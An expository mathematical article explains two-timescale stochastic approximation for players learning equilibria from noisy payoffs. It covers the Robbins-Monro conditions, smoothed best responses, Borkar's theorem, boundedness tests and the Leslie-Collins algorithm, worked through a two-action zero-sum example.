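# Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation for Learning Equilibria from Noisy Rewards

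## The problem: estimating rewards while every player is changing strategy

Stochastic approximation is a family of iterative methods that find the zero of a function from noisy measurements of it. The two-timescale version runs two such iterations together, one with much smaller steps than the other, and each uses the other's current value. Researchers in game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning (the study of several programs that learn by trial and reward in a shared environment) apply it to players who do not know their own payoffs. The aim is to reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The larger steps usually update the reward estimates, and the smaller steps usually update the strategies.

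In engineering, players often don't know their own payoffs. *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a newly built wireless network. The delays on its links determine how users should route their traffic, but nobody can measure those delays until traffic flows. Sensors sent to monitor an unfamiliar phenomenon face a similar problem, because their rewards depend on what they detect.

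### Repeated games and their equilibria

A finite game has N players, and each player i has a finite set of actions. All players choose their actions simultaneously, giving a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N), and each player i receives a reward r_i(a). In a repeated game, the same players play this game at stages k = 0, 1, 2, … and may change their behaviour from one stage to the next.

Players may randomise. A mixed strategy π_i is a probability distribution over player i's actions, with π_i(a_i) the probability of action a_i, and the players draw their actions independently. Write π for the strategies of all players together and π_{-i} for those of everyone except i. Player i's expected reward is then the average of r_i over all joint actions, each weighted by its probability:

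r_i(π) = Σ_a r_i(a) · π_1(a_1) · … · π_N(a_N).

The expression r_i(a_i, π_{-i}) is the expected reward of the single action a_i against the other players' strategies. A player needs to know this quantity to choose well, so almost everything below depends on it.

A strategy profile π* is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, that is, if

r_i(π*) ≥ r_i(π_i, π*_{-i}) − ε

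for every player i and every alternative strategy π_i. With ε = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, although it may exist only in mixed strategies.

A small game will serve as the running example. Two players each choose H or T, and whatever player 1 wins, player 2 loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Player 1's mean payoffs are:

| | Player 2 plays H | Player 2 plays T |
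|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays H | 2 | −1 |
| Player 1 plays T | −1 | 1 |

The actual reward at each stage is the entry in the table plus a random disturbance with mean zero. No pair of fixed actions is stable, because at HH player 2 prefers to switch to T, player 1 then switches to T as well, player 2 goes back to H, and player 1 follows. Both players must therefore mix, and a player is willing to mix only when both actions have the same expected reward. If player 2 plays H with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from H and −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from T. These are equal when 5q = 2, so q = 2/5. If player 1 plays H with probability p, player 2 expects 1 − 3p from H and 2p − 1 from T, which are equal at p = 2/5. Each player therefore plays H with probability 2/5 in the only equilibrium, and player 1 earns 3 · (2/5) − 1 = 0.2 per play on average.

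If both players tossed fair coins instead, player 1 would average 0.25 and could raise that to 0.5 by always playing H. Player 2 would average −0.25 and could raise that to 0 by always playing T. Each player can gain 0.25 by switching, so tossing fair coins is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.25 but not for any smaller ε.

### Two kinds of noise in one reward

A player who repeats the action H in this game sees rewards that jump about, for two separate reasons.

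One source of noise is randomness from outside the game. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, formalise it as a random-payoff game, where player i's reward depends on the joint action and an outside random variable Θ_i. They draw Θ_i afresh at every stage from the same distribution, independently of the actions. Players care about expected reward, so the inequality that defines an equilibrium compares expectations over Θ_i, and the game has the same equilibria as the ordinary game built from its mean payoffs. Chapman and colleagues write the same idea as R_i = r_i(a) + e_i, where the disturbance e_i has mean zero and bounded variance. The disturbance can be larger than the payoff from play, as in Kara and Başar's simulated rock-paper-scissors game, where a player meets three opponents and can win or lose at most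 3 points per stage, while the outside noise adds or subtracts up to 4.

The other source of noise is the opponents' random choices. In the running example, even with no outside noise and player 2 staying at the equilibrium, player 1's action H gives a reward of 2 two-fifths of the time and −1 three-fifths of the time. The reward therefore has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.5.

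Chapman and colleagues rightly distinguish outside noise in a player's rewards from variation caused by the opponents' random choice of actions. A player who can see the others' actions can group rewards by joint action, which leaves only the outside noise. In payoff-based learning, a player sees only its own actions and rewards, so it can't separate the two. Averaging removes the outside noise because its distribution stays the same throughout play. The distribution of the other variation depends on the opponents' strategies, so it changes as they learn.

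### Estimating a mean that stays put

The method for averaging away noise one observation at a time comes from statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who wants the level x at which the mean response M(x) of some experiment equals a target α. The experimenter does not know M and gets only one noisy response y_k at each level x_k tried. One of their applications is a test in which each subject either responds or does not, and the experimenter seeks the level at which a given fraction respond. Their rule moves the level a little after every trial:

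x_{k+1} = x_k + μ_k (α − y_k).

If the response was too high, the next level is lower, and the other way round. They proved that the mean squared error goes to zero for bounded responses and an increasing M, provided that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Later authors state the requirement on the steps as a pair of conditions and call them the Robbins-Monro conditions:

Σ_k μ_k = ∞ and Σ_k μ_k² < ∞.

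Estimating a mean reward is a simple case of the same problem. Let r be the unknown mean reward of an action and Q a running estimate of it, which reinforcement learning calls an action value or Q-value. The function whose zero the player wants is r − Q. The player cannot compute it, but after receiving a reward R the difference R − Q is a noisy measurement of it. This gives the update

Q ← Q + μ_k (R − Q).

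With μ_k equal to one over the number of rewards seen so far, Q is exactly their average. To see what each condition does, subtract r from both sides and write ξ_k = R_k − r for the noise:

Q_{k+1} − r = (1 − μ_k)(Q_k − r) + μ_k ξ_k.

Each update multiplies the old error by 1 − μ_k and adds noise. For steps between 0 and 1, the product of the factors 1 − μ_k tends to zero exactly when the steps sum to infinity. If the sum is finite, part of a bad initial guess stays in the estimate permanently. The added noise has variance proportional to μ_k², so if the squared steps have a finite sum, the total variance added is finite and the noise from late rewards becomes negligible. With a constant step of 0.1, the steps sum to infinity but so do their squares, and the estimate keeps fluctuating around r with about 5 per cent of the variance of a single reward.

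A player with several actions keeps a reward estimate for each and updates only the estimate for the action just played. Chapman and colleagues use step sizes of the form (C + n)^(−ρ), where n is the number of times the player has tried that action, C is a positive constant and 1/2 < ρ ≤ 1. The steps sum to infinity because ρ is at most 1, and their squares have a finite sum because ρ is greater than 1/2. If the player also tries every action infinitely often, the estimates converge with probability one to the true mean rewards, provided those means do not change.

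### What goes wrong when the others learn

In a game, the mean reward of an action is r_i(a_i, π_{-i}), which changes whenever another player changes strategy. Suppose that in the running example player 2 begins by always playing H, and player 1 averages the rewards from 1,000 tries of each action. The estimates are near 2 for H and −1 for T, both correct. Player 2 then notices the losses and switches to T for good. The true means are now −1 for H and 1 for T, but the averages still include the first 1,000 tries of each action. After m more tries of each, they are near (2000 − m)/(1000 + m) for H and (m − 1000)/(1000 + m) for T. Player 1's estimates rank the two actions correctly again only when m passes 1,500, and an opponent who is still adapting will have changed strategy again long before that.

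The error equation shows where the guarantee breaks. Let r_k be the mean reward at stage k, now allowed to move. Then

Q_{k+1} − r_{k+1} = (1 − μ_k)(Q_k − r_k) + μ_k ξ_k − (r_{k+1} − r_k).

The last term is new. If the opponents change their strategies in steps of about the same size as μ_k, each play moves the target by about as much as the update corrects. Smaller steps do not help, because the movement and the correction shrink together. There is also feedback, because a player who acts on a stale estimate changes everyone else's rewards.

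The multi-agent literature calls this problem non-stationarity and still treats it as a basic difficulty. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that a learner's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment stay fixed, which voids the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger the less the learners know about each other's policies, which makes payoff-based learning the hardest case. *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) notes that, outside games where all players share one reward, estimates of action values may not change fast enough to keep up with the opponents.

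### Smoothed best responses

Even a player with perfect estimates needs a rule for turning them into a strategy. Leslie and Collins give two reasons against the obvious rule of playing the action with the highest estimated value.

The first is indifference. At a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses has the same expected reward. In the running example, player 1 earns 0.2 from H, 0.2 from T and 0.2 from any mixture of them, so player 1 has no reason based on these values to play H with probability 2/5. The equilibrium probability is 2/5 because it makes player 2 indifferent, which player 1 cannot infer from its own action values. Learners who choose from values alone therefore cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium, as Leslie and Collins state in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*.

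The other reason is that a player's best response can change abruptly. Player 1's advantage from H over T is (3q − 1) − (1 − 2q) = 5q − 2. If player 2 plays H with probability 0.39, the advantage is −0.05 and the best response is always T, and at 0.41 it is +0.05 and the best response is always H. Estimates from noisy rewards almost never tie exactly, so a player who maximises will hardly ever mix, and tiny errors will switch its play between always H and always T. This jump also violates a requirement of the standard theory of stochastic approximation, that the average update vary continuously with the current values.

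Their remedy is to reward randomness slightly. The smoothed best response to π_{-i} is the strategy π_i that maximises

r_i(π_i, π_{-i}) + τ v_i(π_i).

Here τ > 0 is the temperature and v_i is a smooth, strictly concave function whose slope becomes infinite as the probability of any action approaches zero. Strict concavity makes the maximiser unique, and the infinite slope ensures that every action keeps a positive probability. The player therefore goes on testing all its actions without any separate rule for exploration. The usual choice for v_i is the entropy −Σ π_i(a) log π_i(a). Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common constant gives Q(a) − τ log π_i(a) = constant, and hence the softmax rule

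π_i(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ).

As τ goes to zero, this rule approaches an exact best response, and as τ grows, it approaches a uniform choice. With τ = 0.1, the change in player 2's behaviour from 0.39 to 0.41 moves player 1's probability of H from about 0.38 to about 0.62, whereas an exact best response would move it from 0 to 1.

Smoothing changes the destination too. A Nash distribution is a profile in which every player's strategy is the smoothed best response to the others. Because the smoothed response is continuous, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists, as Leslie (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in games*, observes. It is generally a different point from the Nash equilibrium. Against q = 2/5, player 1's two actions have equal value and softmax plays H half the time, so the pair (2/5, 2/5) does not reproduce itself. With softmax the Nash distribution of the running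 example solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(5q − 2)/τ)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − 5p)/τ)),

and it approaches the equilibrium as τ shrinks.

The argument against exact maximisation is strong only when players' current strategies must converge. Kara and Başar keep the exact maximum, add a fixed probability of random exploration, and require only that the long-run frequencies of play approach an equilibrium.

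### Two speeds

One way to keep expected rewards from shifting during estimation is for all players to hold their strategies fixed and play until their estimates are good. They then all adjust their strategies a little and repeat the process. *Multiple-timescales learning in games* (Leslie, 2025) describes this scheme as an inner loop and identifies two weaknesses. The players must agree on when to hold their strategies fixed, which is awkward if they may not know that they are in a game, and somebody must decide how many plays are enough.

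Using two step sizes makes the pauses unnecessary. All players update their estimates and strategies at every play, with steps of size μ_k for the estimates and λ_k for the strategies, where λ_k/μ_k tends to zero. The opponents' strategies therefore change little while the estimates adjust, so the ordinary argument for a fixed mean nearly applies, and the estimates have caught up by the time the strategies change appreciably. Both step-size sequences satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, so the strategies can still move as far as they need to. A theorem on coupled recursions makes this argument rigorous.

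Leslie compared equal and separated step sizes on rock-scissors-paper, in a model where a large population shares one set of action values and gradually shifts its mix of actions towards the softmax response. With both step sizes equal to k^(−0.8), the mix was still cycling after 500,000 plays, and the estimates lagged visibly behind the true values. With k^(−0.7) for the estimates and k^(−1) for the mix, the estimates followed the true values closely and the mix spiralled inwards, though it had not fully settled by the end of the run. The step sizes separate slowly, since the ratio of the mix's step to the estimates' step is k^(−0.3), which is still about 0.02 at the 500,000th play. Leslie found that equal step sizes worked as well in simpler games with no tendency to cycle, such as Hawk-Dove, a standard model of contests between aggressive and peaceable animals.

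## How two coupled recursions are analysed together

Borkar (1997) proved the theorem behind the two-speed argument in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*. An early use was actor-critic learning, in which a single learner estimates how well its current policy performs (the critic) and uses the estimate to improve the policy (the actor). According to Leslie and Collins, such methods had worked in practice for some time with little theory to support them. Leslie and Collins adapted an analysis by Konda and Borkar to games, with a player's action values as the critic and its mixed strategy as the actor.

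### Borkar's theorem

Let x_k be the slow variable and y_k the fast one. Both may be vectors. They follow

x_{k+1} = x_k + λ_k [F(x_k, y_k) + u_{k+1}],

y_{k+1} = y_k + μ_k [G(x_k, y_k) + w_{k+1}].

The functions F and G are the drifts, meaning the average directions of movement, and u and w are noise. In a game, x usually holds the strategies and y the reward estimates. The theorem has five conditions:

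- F and G are Lipschitz, which means that changing their inputs by a distance d changes their outputs by at most Ld, for some constant L.
- Both step-size sequences satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, and λ_k/μ_k → 0.
- The iterates x_k and y_k stay bounded with probability one.
- The noise sums out: the series Σ λ_k u_{k+1} and Σ μ_k w_{k+1} converge with probability one.
- For every fixed x, the equation y' = G(x, y) has exactly one rest point ξ(x), which is stable and attracts all solutions, and ξ is itself Lipschitz. (The letter ξ no longer stands for noise.)

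The noise condition holds, for example, when each noise term, given the past, has mean zero and variance at most K(1 + ‖x_k‖² + ‖y_k‖²) for some constant K. If the iterates are bounded and the squared steps have a finite sum, then each series has finite total variance and converges by the martingale convergence theorem.

Under these conditions the tracking error ‖y_k − ξ(x_k)‖ tends to zero with probability one, and the slow variable follows the equation

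x' = F(x, ξ(x)),

which comes from substituting the rest point for the fast variable. If this reduced equation also has a single rest point x* that is stable and attracts every solution, then (x_k, y_k) converges to (x*, ξ(x*)).

For players estimating their rewards, ξ(x) is the list of true expected rewards against the current strategies. In the long run, the players therefore learn as if they all knew these rewards exactly.

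### What it means to follow a differential equation

The recursion produces separate points, whereas a differential equation has continuous solutions. To compare them, place x_n at time t_n = λ_0 + … + λ_{n−1} and join successive points with straight lines. Call the resulting path X(t), and write φ_h(x) for the point that a solution of the reduced equation reaches after time h if it starts at x. The path X is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the equation if, for every T > 0,

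lim_{t→∞} sup_{0≤h≤T} ‖X(t + h) − φ_h(X(t))‖ = 0.

If a solution starts from the path's position at time t and both run for a further time T, the largest gap between them during that window tends to zero as t grows.

Because the comparison restarts at every t, the path may end up far from any single solution. For example, the solutions of x' = 0 are constant. The path sin(log(1 + t)) moves by at most T/(1 + t) in a window of length T starting at time t, so it is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of this equation. But it keeps swinging between −1 and 1 forever, more and more slowly.

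That can happen only because solutions of x' = 0 stay where they start. Leslie and Collins use a result of Michel Benaïm for equations with a global attractor, a set towards which all solutions move. Under this result, every point that the pseudotrajectory keeps returning to lies in the attractor. If the attractor is a single point, the pseudotrajectory converges to it.

### The proof, on two clocks

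Begin by measuring time with the fast steps, so that play n happens at time μ_0 + … + μ_{n−1}. With the fast step in front, the slow recursion becomes

x_{k+1} = x_k + μ_k · (λ_k/μ_k) [F(x_k, y_k) + u_{k+1}].

Consider a window of length T on this clock, starting at a late play n. The drift moves x during the window by at most about T times the largest value of (λ_k/μ_k)‖F‖ from play n onwards. Since the iterates stay bounded, so does ‖F‖, and the ratio tends to zero, so this movement vanishes as n grows. The noise in x contributes a stretch of the convergent series Σ λ_k u_{k+1}, which vanishes too. On the fast clock, then, the pair (x, y) behaves like a solution of

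x' = 0, y' = G(x, y).

To check this for y, we compare the recursion with the exact solution of the second equation that starts at the same point, with x fixed. The two differ because x moves slightly, y is noisy, and the recursion takes steps of finite size. If the combined effect over the window is at most δ, the Lipschitz condition on G keeps the gap below δe^{LT}. The window length T is fixed and δ tends to zero, so the gap also tends to zero.

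It follows that y_k tracks ξ(x_k). The iterates stay in a bounded region, so for any tolerance ε, some time T is long enough for the solution to get within ε of ξ(x) from any starting point in that region. Late in the run, the recursion ends each window of length T within ε of the solution, and therefore within 2ε of ξ(x), apart from a vanishing error caused by the movement in x. Every late play is the end of such a window, and ε is arbitrary, so ‖y_k − ξ(x_k)‖ → 0.

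Now measure time with the slow steps instead, and write the slow recursion as

x_{k+1} = x_k + λ_k [F(x_k, ξ(x_k)) + d_k + u_{k+1}], where d_k = F(x_k, y_k) − F(x_k, ξ(x_k)).

The term d_k is the error from using y_k in place of its rest point ξ(x_k). By the Lipschitz condition, its size is at most L‖y_k − ξ(x_k)‖, which tends to zero, as just shown. The comparison used on the fast timescale therefore applies here too, with d_k as one more small disturbance, and it shows that X is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of x' = F(x, ξ(x)).

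In his later paper, *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024), Borkar calls the slow variable "quasi-static" on the fast timescale and the fast variable "quasi-equilibrated" on the slow one. One unit of slow time contains about μ_k/λ_k units of fast time. This ratio grows without limit, so the fast variable has more and more time to settle. Leslie and Collins extend the argument to more than two timescales by applying it to one timescale at a time.

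### When a condition fails

The Lipschitz condition on F rules out exact best responses, because they jump where two actions have equal value. Near such a jump, the term d_k can stay large however small the tracking error becomes, so the slow-clock half of the proof fails. The smoothed best response avoids this because it changes at most in proportion to the error, although the constant L grows as the temperature falls.

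A jump in ξ causes a similar problem on the fast timescale. Suppose the fast variable y is the strategy of an opponent who moves towards an exact best response. The rest point ξ(x) switches from one action to another when x crosses a threshold, and after each crossing y has to move all the way to the new rest point. If x keeps returning to the threshold, the tracking error need not vanish.

Noise that does not average out changes where the slow variable x converges. For example, if the measurements of F have a constant bias b, x follows F + b instead of F. Constant step sizes leave a permanent fluctuation, as in the single estimate of a mean reward. If the slow step sizes have a finite sum, the slow recursion covers only a finite span of time, so x can stop before reaching the point it would otherwise converge to.

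The uniqueness of the fast rest point is harder to guarantee. Borkar notes that gradient descent on a non-convex function can have several rest points, and in 2024 he worked out what still holds without uniqueness. The long-run distributions of the fast equation with x fixed replace the rest point. If the fast variable cycles, for instance, one such distribution gives the share of time it spends in each part of the cycle. Averaging F over each distribution gives a set of possible directions for x. The slow variable then follows a differential inclusion, which is like a differential equation but allows a set of directions at each point instead of only one.

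This conclusion can be very weak. Suppose the fast equation is y' = y − y³, whose solutions settle at 1 or −1 depending on where they start, and let F(x, y) = y. The possible directions for x then fill the whole interval from −1 to 1, so the result does not determine whether x rises or falls. Borkar leaves the choice among the fast equation's long-run distributions as an open problem. There are known results in which noise favours some distributions over others, but he doubts that they apply here because the noise in these recursions fades too quickly.

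The theorem puts no such restriction on the reduced slow equation. If that equation cycles, the slow variable can cycle too, while the fast variable keeps tracking it.

### A linear example

The condition on the ratio of the steps is easiest to understand in a case that one can solve. Let

x' = 2x − 3y, y' = c(x − y),

where the constant c says how fast y moves relative to x. With x fixed, y settles at ξ(x) = x. Substituting y = x into the other equation gives x' = 2x − 3x = −x, which is stable. The theorem therefore predicts that both variables go to zero if the step sizes separate.

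The joint system may behave differently. Without the term −3y, x would grow at rate 2, and if y follows x too slowly, this term acts too late to stabilise the system. A system of two linear equations is stable exactly when its matrix has negative trace and positive determinant. Here the trace is 2 − c and the determinant is c, so the system is unstable for c below 2 and stable for c above 2. At c = 1 solutions spiral outwards, growing like e^{t/2}. At c = 2 they cycle indefinitely, and at c = 10 they decay at rates of about 1.55 and 6.45. As c grows further, the slower rate approaches 1, the rate of the reduced equation.

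For recursions with step sizes λ_k and μ_k, the ratio μ_k/λ_k corresponds to c. Equal steps give c = 1, and without timescale separation the recursions diverge here, even though the fast equation and the reduced equation are both stable.

The ratio λ_k/μ_k need not tend to zero, however. With λ_k = 1/k and μ_k = 3/k it is always 1/3, and both variables converge to zero. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, shows more generally that if the fast and reduced equations both converge exponentially fast, and suitable regularity conditions hold, the joint system is stable whenever λ_k/μ_k is below some positive threshold. In the example the threshold is 1/2. In general it depends on how strongly the variables affect each other, and players who do not know their payoffs cannot compute it. The practical reason to use a ratio that tends to zero is that it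 eventually falls below any such threshold.

The joint system can take many plays to become stable. With slow steps k^(−0.7) and fast steps k^(−0.6), c equals k^0.1 at play k and exceeds 2 only after play 1,024. Until then the joint system is unstable, and errors can grow. After a million plays c is still only about 4, so the ratio λ_k/μ_k is about 0.25, and the joint system spirals inwards, whereas solutions of the reduced equation go straight to zero. The spiralling stops when c passes about 7.5, after more than 500 million plays.

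### Lag and noise in the tracking error

How far the fast variable is from its rest point at a given play depends on two effects that pull the choice of μ_k in opposite directions. Take the simplest fast recursion, in which y moves towards ξ(x) in proportion to the distance. Its tracking error e_k = y_k − ξ(x_k) satisfies

e_{k+1} = (1 − μ_k) e_k + μ_k w_{k+1} − [ξ(x_{k+1}) − ξ(x_k)].

This is the earlier error equation for a moving mean reward, with ξ(x_k) as the mean. The target moves by order λ_k per play, because x takes steps of that size, while the update removes a fraction μ_k of the existing error. These effects balance at an error of order λ_k/μ_k, which is the lag. The noise adds variance of about μ_k²σ² per play, where σ² is the variance of w, and the same shrinking factor keeps the accumulated variance at about μ_kσ²/2, so the noise contributes an error of order √μ_k. A larger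 fast step μ_k therefore reduces the lag but increases the error from noise.

Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, prove a bound of this form for a broad class of recursions. They assume that the average fast update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two values of y closer together by at least a fixed factor, and that the fast iterates stay bounded. They divide the run into blocks of roughly equal slow time. Within each block, the tracking error is at most a shrinking remainder of the error at the start, plus a constant times

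δ + μ_k + λ_k/μ_k,

with the step sizes taken at the start of the block. Here δ is an allowance for noise, and the probability that the noise exceeds it is at most a multiple of the number of plays in the block times exp(−constant · δ²/μ_k). Noise much larger than √μ_k is therefore rare. For the bound to hold at every late play, and not just at most of them, δ has to be larger by a factor of about √log k. With fast steps k^(−a) and slow steps k^(−b), where 1/2 < a < b ≤ 1, the tracking error is of order k^(−min(a/2, b−a)) up to this factor. The best exponent that the bound gives is 1/3, at a = 2/3 and b = 1.

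The following figures apply after a million plays. Slow time is the sum of the slow step sizes so far and measures how far the recursion has moved along the reduced equation.

| Slow steps, fast steps | Lag scale λ_k/μ_k | Noise scale √μ_k | Slow time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−0.7), k^(−0.6) | 0.25 | 0.016 | 208 |
| k^(−0.9), k^(−0.6) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 30 |
| k^(−1), k^(−2/3) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 14 |

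The last schedule tracks better than the first, with a lag scale 25 times smaller, but its slow variable has had about one-fifteenth as much slow time to reach equilibrium.

The actual errors also depend on the game. In the running example, player 1's expected reward from H is 3q − 1, which changes three times as fast as player 2's probability q of playing H. Suppose q is changing by 0.2 per unit of slow time. Under the first schedule, if player 1 could update the estimate for H at every play, the lag after a million plays would be about 3 · 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.15. The rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which would add noise of about 0.017 to the estimate. If player 1 plays H only half the time, it updates the estimate half as often and the lag doubles to about 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 a player could gain by deviating when both toss fair coins.

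The lag is proportional to the speed of the slow variable, so it shrinks faster than λ_k/μ_k if the strategies converge. If they cycle, it shrinks only as fast as λ_k/μ_k.

### Keeping the iterates bounded

The proof uses boundedness to limit the slow variable's movement on the fast timescale, to choose one window length for all starting points, and to keep the noise variance finite. Borkar assumed boundedness in 1997 and again in 2024, noting that it usually needs a separate proof.

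In repeated games, the iterates often stay bounded automatically. Strategies are probabilities, so they cannot leave a bounded set. An action value updated with a step between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of its old value and the latest reward, so it stays bounded if the rewards are bounded. This argument fails if the external noise in the rewards is unbounded, as with a normal distribution. It also fails for recursions that do not take averages, such as the linear example.

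Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general test for a single recursion with drift h. They look at the drift from very far away, by defining

h_s(x) = h(sx)/s

and letting s go to infinity. Terms that do not grow with x disappear. If a limit h_∞ exists and zero is an asymptotically stable rest point of x' = h_∞(x), then the iterates stay bounded with probability one, given a Lipschitz drift and the usual conditions on noise and steps. For an estimate Q of a fixed mean reward r, the drift is r − Q and the scaled drift is r/s − Q. Its limit is −Q, which pulls every large estimate back towards zero.

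*A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* (Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar, 2017) extends the test to two timescales, and *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) extends it to any number. The extended test scales both drifts and repeats the two-timescale analysis on the limits. The scaled fast equation must have a globally stable rest point for each x. When that rest point is substituted into the scaled slow equation, zero must be the slow equation's globally stable rest point. Scaling leaves the linear example unchanged, and its reduced equation x' = −x passes the test. Its iterates therefore stay bounded whenever λ_k/μ_k tends to zero, even if they grow during the first thousand plays.

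These results for two timescales concerned noise drawn independently at each step. In reinforcement learning the noise often comes from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on its current one, such as the changing state of an environment. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, extended both boundedness and convergence to this case. Most earlier proofs compared the fast variable with the slow variable at the same step, a comparison that they could not establish with Markovian noise. They showed instead that

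‖y_n‖ ≤ K (1 + max_{i≤n} ‖x_i‖),

where K is finite but may differ from run to run. The largest slow value so far thus limits the fast one, and this weaker comparison is enough to rule out unbounded growth.

Vidyasagar obtains boundedness in another way, with a martingale argument that follows the expected change in a single quantity from one step to the next. It uses Lyapunov functions, which decrease along the solutions of an equation and so prove that they converge. Place the slow rest point at x = 0. The conditions are as follows:

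- F, G and ξ are Lipschitz.
- A function V_S(x) lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖², and along the reduced equation it falls at a rate of at least a positive multiple of ‖x‖².
- A function V_F(x, y) does the same for the fast equation with x fixed, with the tracking error ‖y − ξ(x)‖ in place of ‖x‖.
- Both functions have Lipschitz gradients, and the gradient of V_F with respect to x is zero wherever y = ξ(x).
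- The squared steps have finite sums. The noise may have a bias and a variance that grow with ‖x‖ and the tracking error, up to limits that may change over time. The sum of the steps times the bias limits must be finite, and so must the sum of the squared steps times the variance limits.

The last condition allows the bounds on the noise variance to grow during the run if the step sizes shrink fast enough to compensate, but it requires any bias to fade. When the noise is unbiased and its variance bound is fixed, the Robbins-Monro conditions already imply this condition.

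The proof combines the two functions into a weighted average V and shows that, given the past, the expected value of V_{k+1} is at most

(1 + f_k) V_k + g_k − h_k,

where f_k, g_k and h_k are non-negative and the sums of f_k and g_k are finite. A theorem of Robbins and Siegmund then gives two conclusions with probability one: V_k converges to some finite value, and the sum of h_k is finite. Convergence of V_k keeps x_k and y_k bounded. The finite sum of h_k implies that Σ λ_k V_k is finite, and since Σ λ_k is infinite, the limit of V_k must be zero. Boundedness and convergence thus come out of the same inequality.

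Boundedness depends on separation, or at least on a small enough fixed ratio λ_k/μ_k, contrary to Vidyasagar's remark that it does not need λ_k/μ_k → 0. With V_S = x² and V_F = (y − x)², the linear example meets all the conditions listed above, yet its iterates grow like √k when both steps equal 1/k and there is no noise. The proof requires h_k to be non-negative, which the argument establishes only once the ratio is below the stability threshold. The convergence theorem is unaffected because it already assumes that the ratio tends to zero.

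A more serious limit for games, which Vidyasagar acknowledges, is that the method works poorly when the equations have several solutions. The function V_S must be positive everywhere except at x = 0 and must keep decreasing until x reaches 0, which is impossible if the reduced equation has a second rest point. A game in which two players only want to choose the same action has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and at a low temperature it has a Nash distribution near each. No single V_S can cover such a game, but Borkar's argument still shows that the strategies follow the reduced equation.

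## Learning from one's own rewards alone: fast action values, slow strategies

In 2003 Leslie and Collins published a payoff-based algorithm that updates action values quickly and strategies slowly. It works even when players do not know they have opponents.

### One play of the algorithm

Each player keeps a value Q_k(a) for each of its actions and a mixed strategy π_k. (These formulas omit the player's index i.) Write β(Q) for the smoothed best response to the values Q. At play k, every player does the following:

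1. It draws an action a_k from π_k and receives a reward R_k.
2. It updates the value of that action and leaves its other values unchanged:
Q_{k+1}(a_k) = Q_k(a_k) + μ_k [R_k − Q_k(a_k)].
3. It moves its strategy a small way towards the smoothed best response:
π_{k+1} = π_k + λ_k [β(Q_k) − π_k].

Player 1 in the running example might have temperature τ = 0.5, values of 0 for both actions, and a strategy that plays H with probability 0.3. Suppose player 1 plays H and receives 1.6, perhaps because player 2 also played H and the disturbance was −0.4. With μ_k = 0.3, the value of H rises to 0.3 · 1.6 = 0.48, and the value of T stays at 0. The strategy step uses the old values, which are both 0, so the smoothed best response plays H with probability 0.5. With λ_k = 0.05, the probability of H moves from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.05 · (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.31.

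The reward of 1.6 affects the strategy only at the next play. The softmax response to the values 0.48 and 0 plays H with probability 0.72, so with the same λ the probability of H then rises from 0.31 to about 0.33. If player 1 had used the new values immediately, the first step would have ended at 0.321 instead of 0.31. The difference is of order λ_k μ_k, which has a finite sum, so the choice does not affect the long-run analysis. Using the old values is convenient because the strategy step is then deterministic given the current values and strategy, so the slow recursion has no noise of its own.

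### The fast equation

To apply Borkar's theorem, freeze everyone's strategy. The value Q(a) changes only when the player chooses a, which happens with probability π(a), and the expected change is then μ_k [r(a, π_{-i}) − Q(a)]. Multiplying by the probability and dividing by μ_k gives the fast equation

Q'(a) = π(a) [r(a, π_{-i}) − Q(a)].

Its solutions approach the true expected reward r(a, π_{-i}) as long as the probability π(a) is positive. The remaining error shrinks like e^{−π(a)t}, so π(a) affects only the speed of convergence. If π(a) = 0, the value never changes and every number is a rest point. The theorem then no longer applies, because it requires a single rest point. A player who had dropped an action after a few unlucky rewards would keep the wrong estimate permanently.

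When rewards are bounded, the smoothed best response prevents this. Leslie argues that the values then stay bounded, so the response to them gives each action at least some fixed positive probability. The strategy is a weighted average of its starting point and these responses, so its action probabilities cannot approach zero either. In the running example without outside noise, the value of H never exceeds 2 and the value of T never falls below −1, provided they start within those bounds. The softmax probability of T is therefore at least 1/(1 + e^{3/τ}).

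At τ = 0.5 this lower limit is about 0.0025, or one play in 400. At τ = 0.1 it is about 10^{−13}, or one play in ten trillion. The proof holds at both temperatures, but a player who tries an action that rarely has no useful estimate of its value. The estimate for an action played with probability π(a) has a lag of order λ_k/(μ_k π(a)), so estimates are worst for the actions a player rarely plays.

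### The slow equation

The strategy step already has the form that the theorem requires, with average direction β(Q) − π. Replacing the values by the true expected rewards gives

π_i' = β_i(π_{-i}) − π_i,

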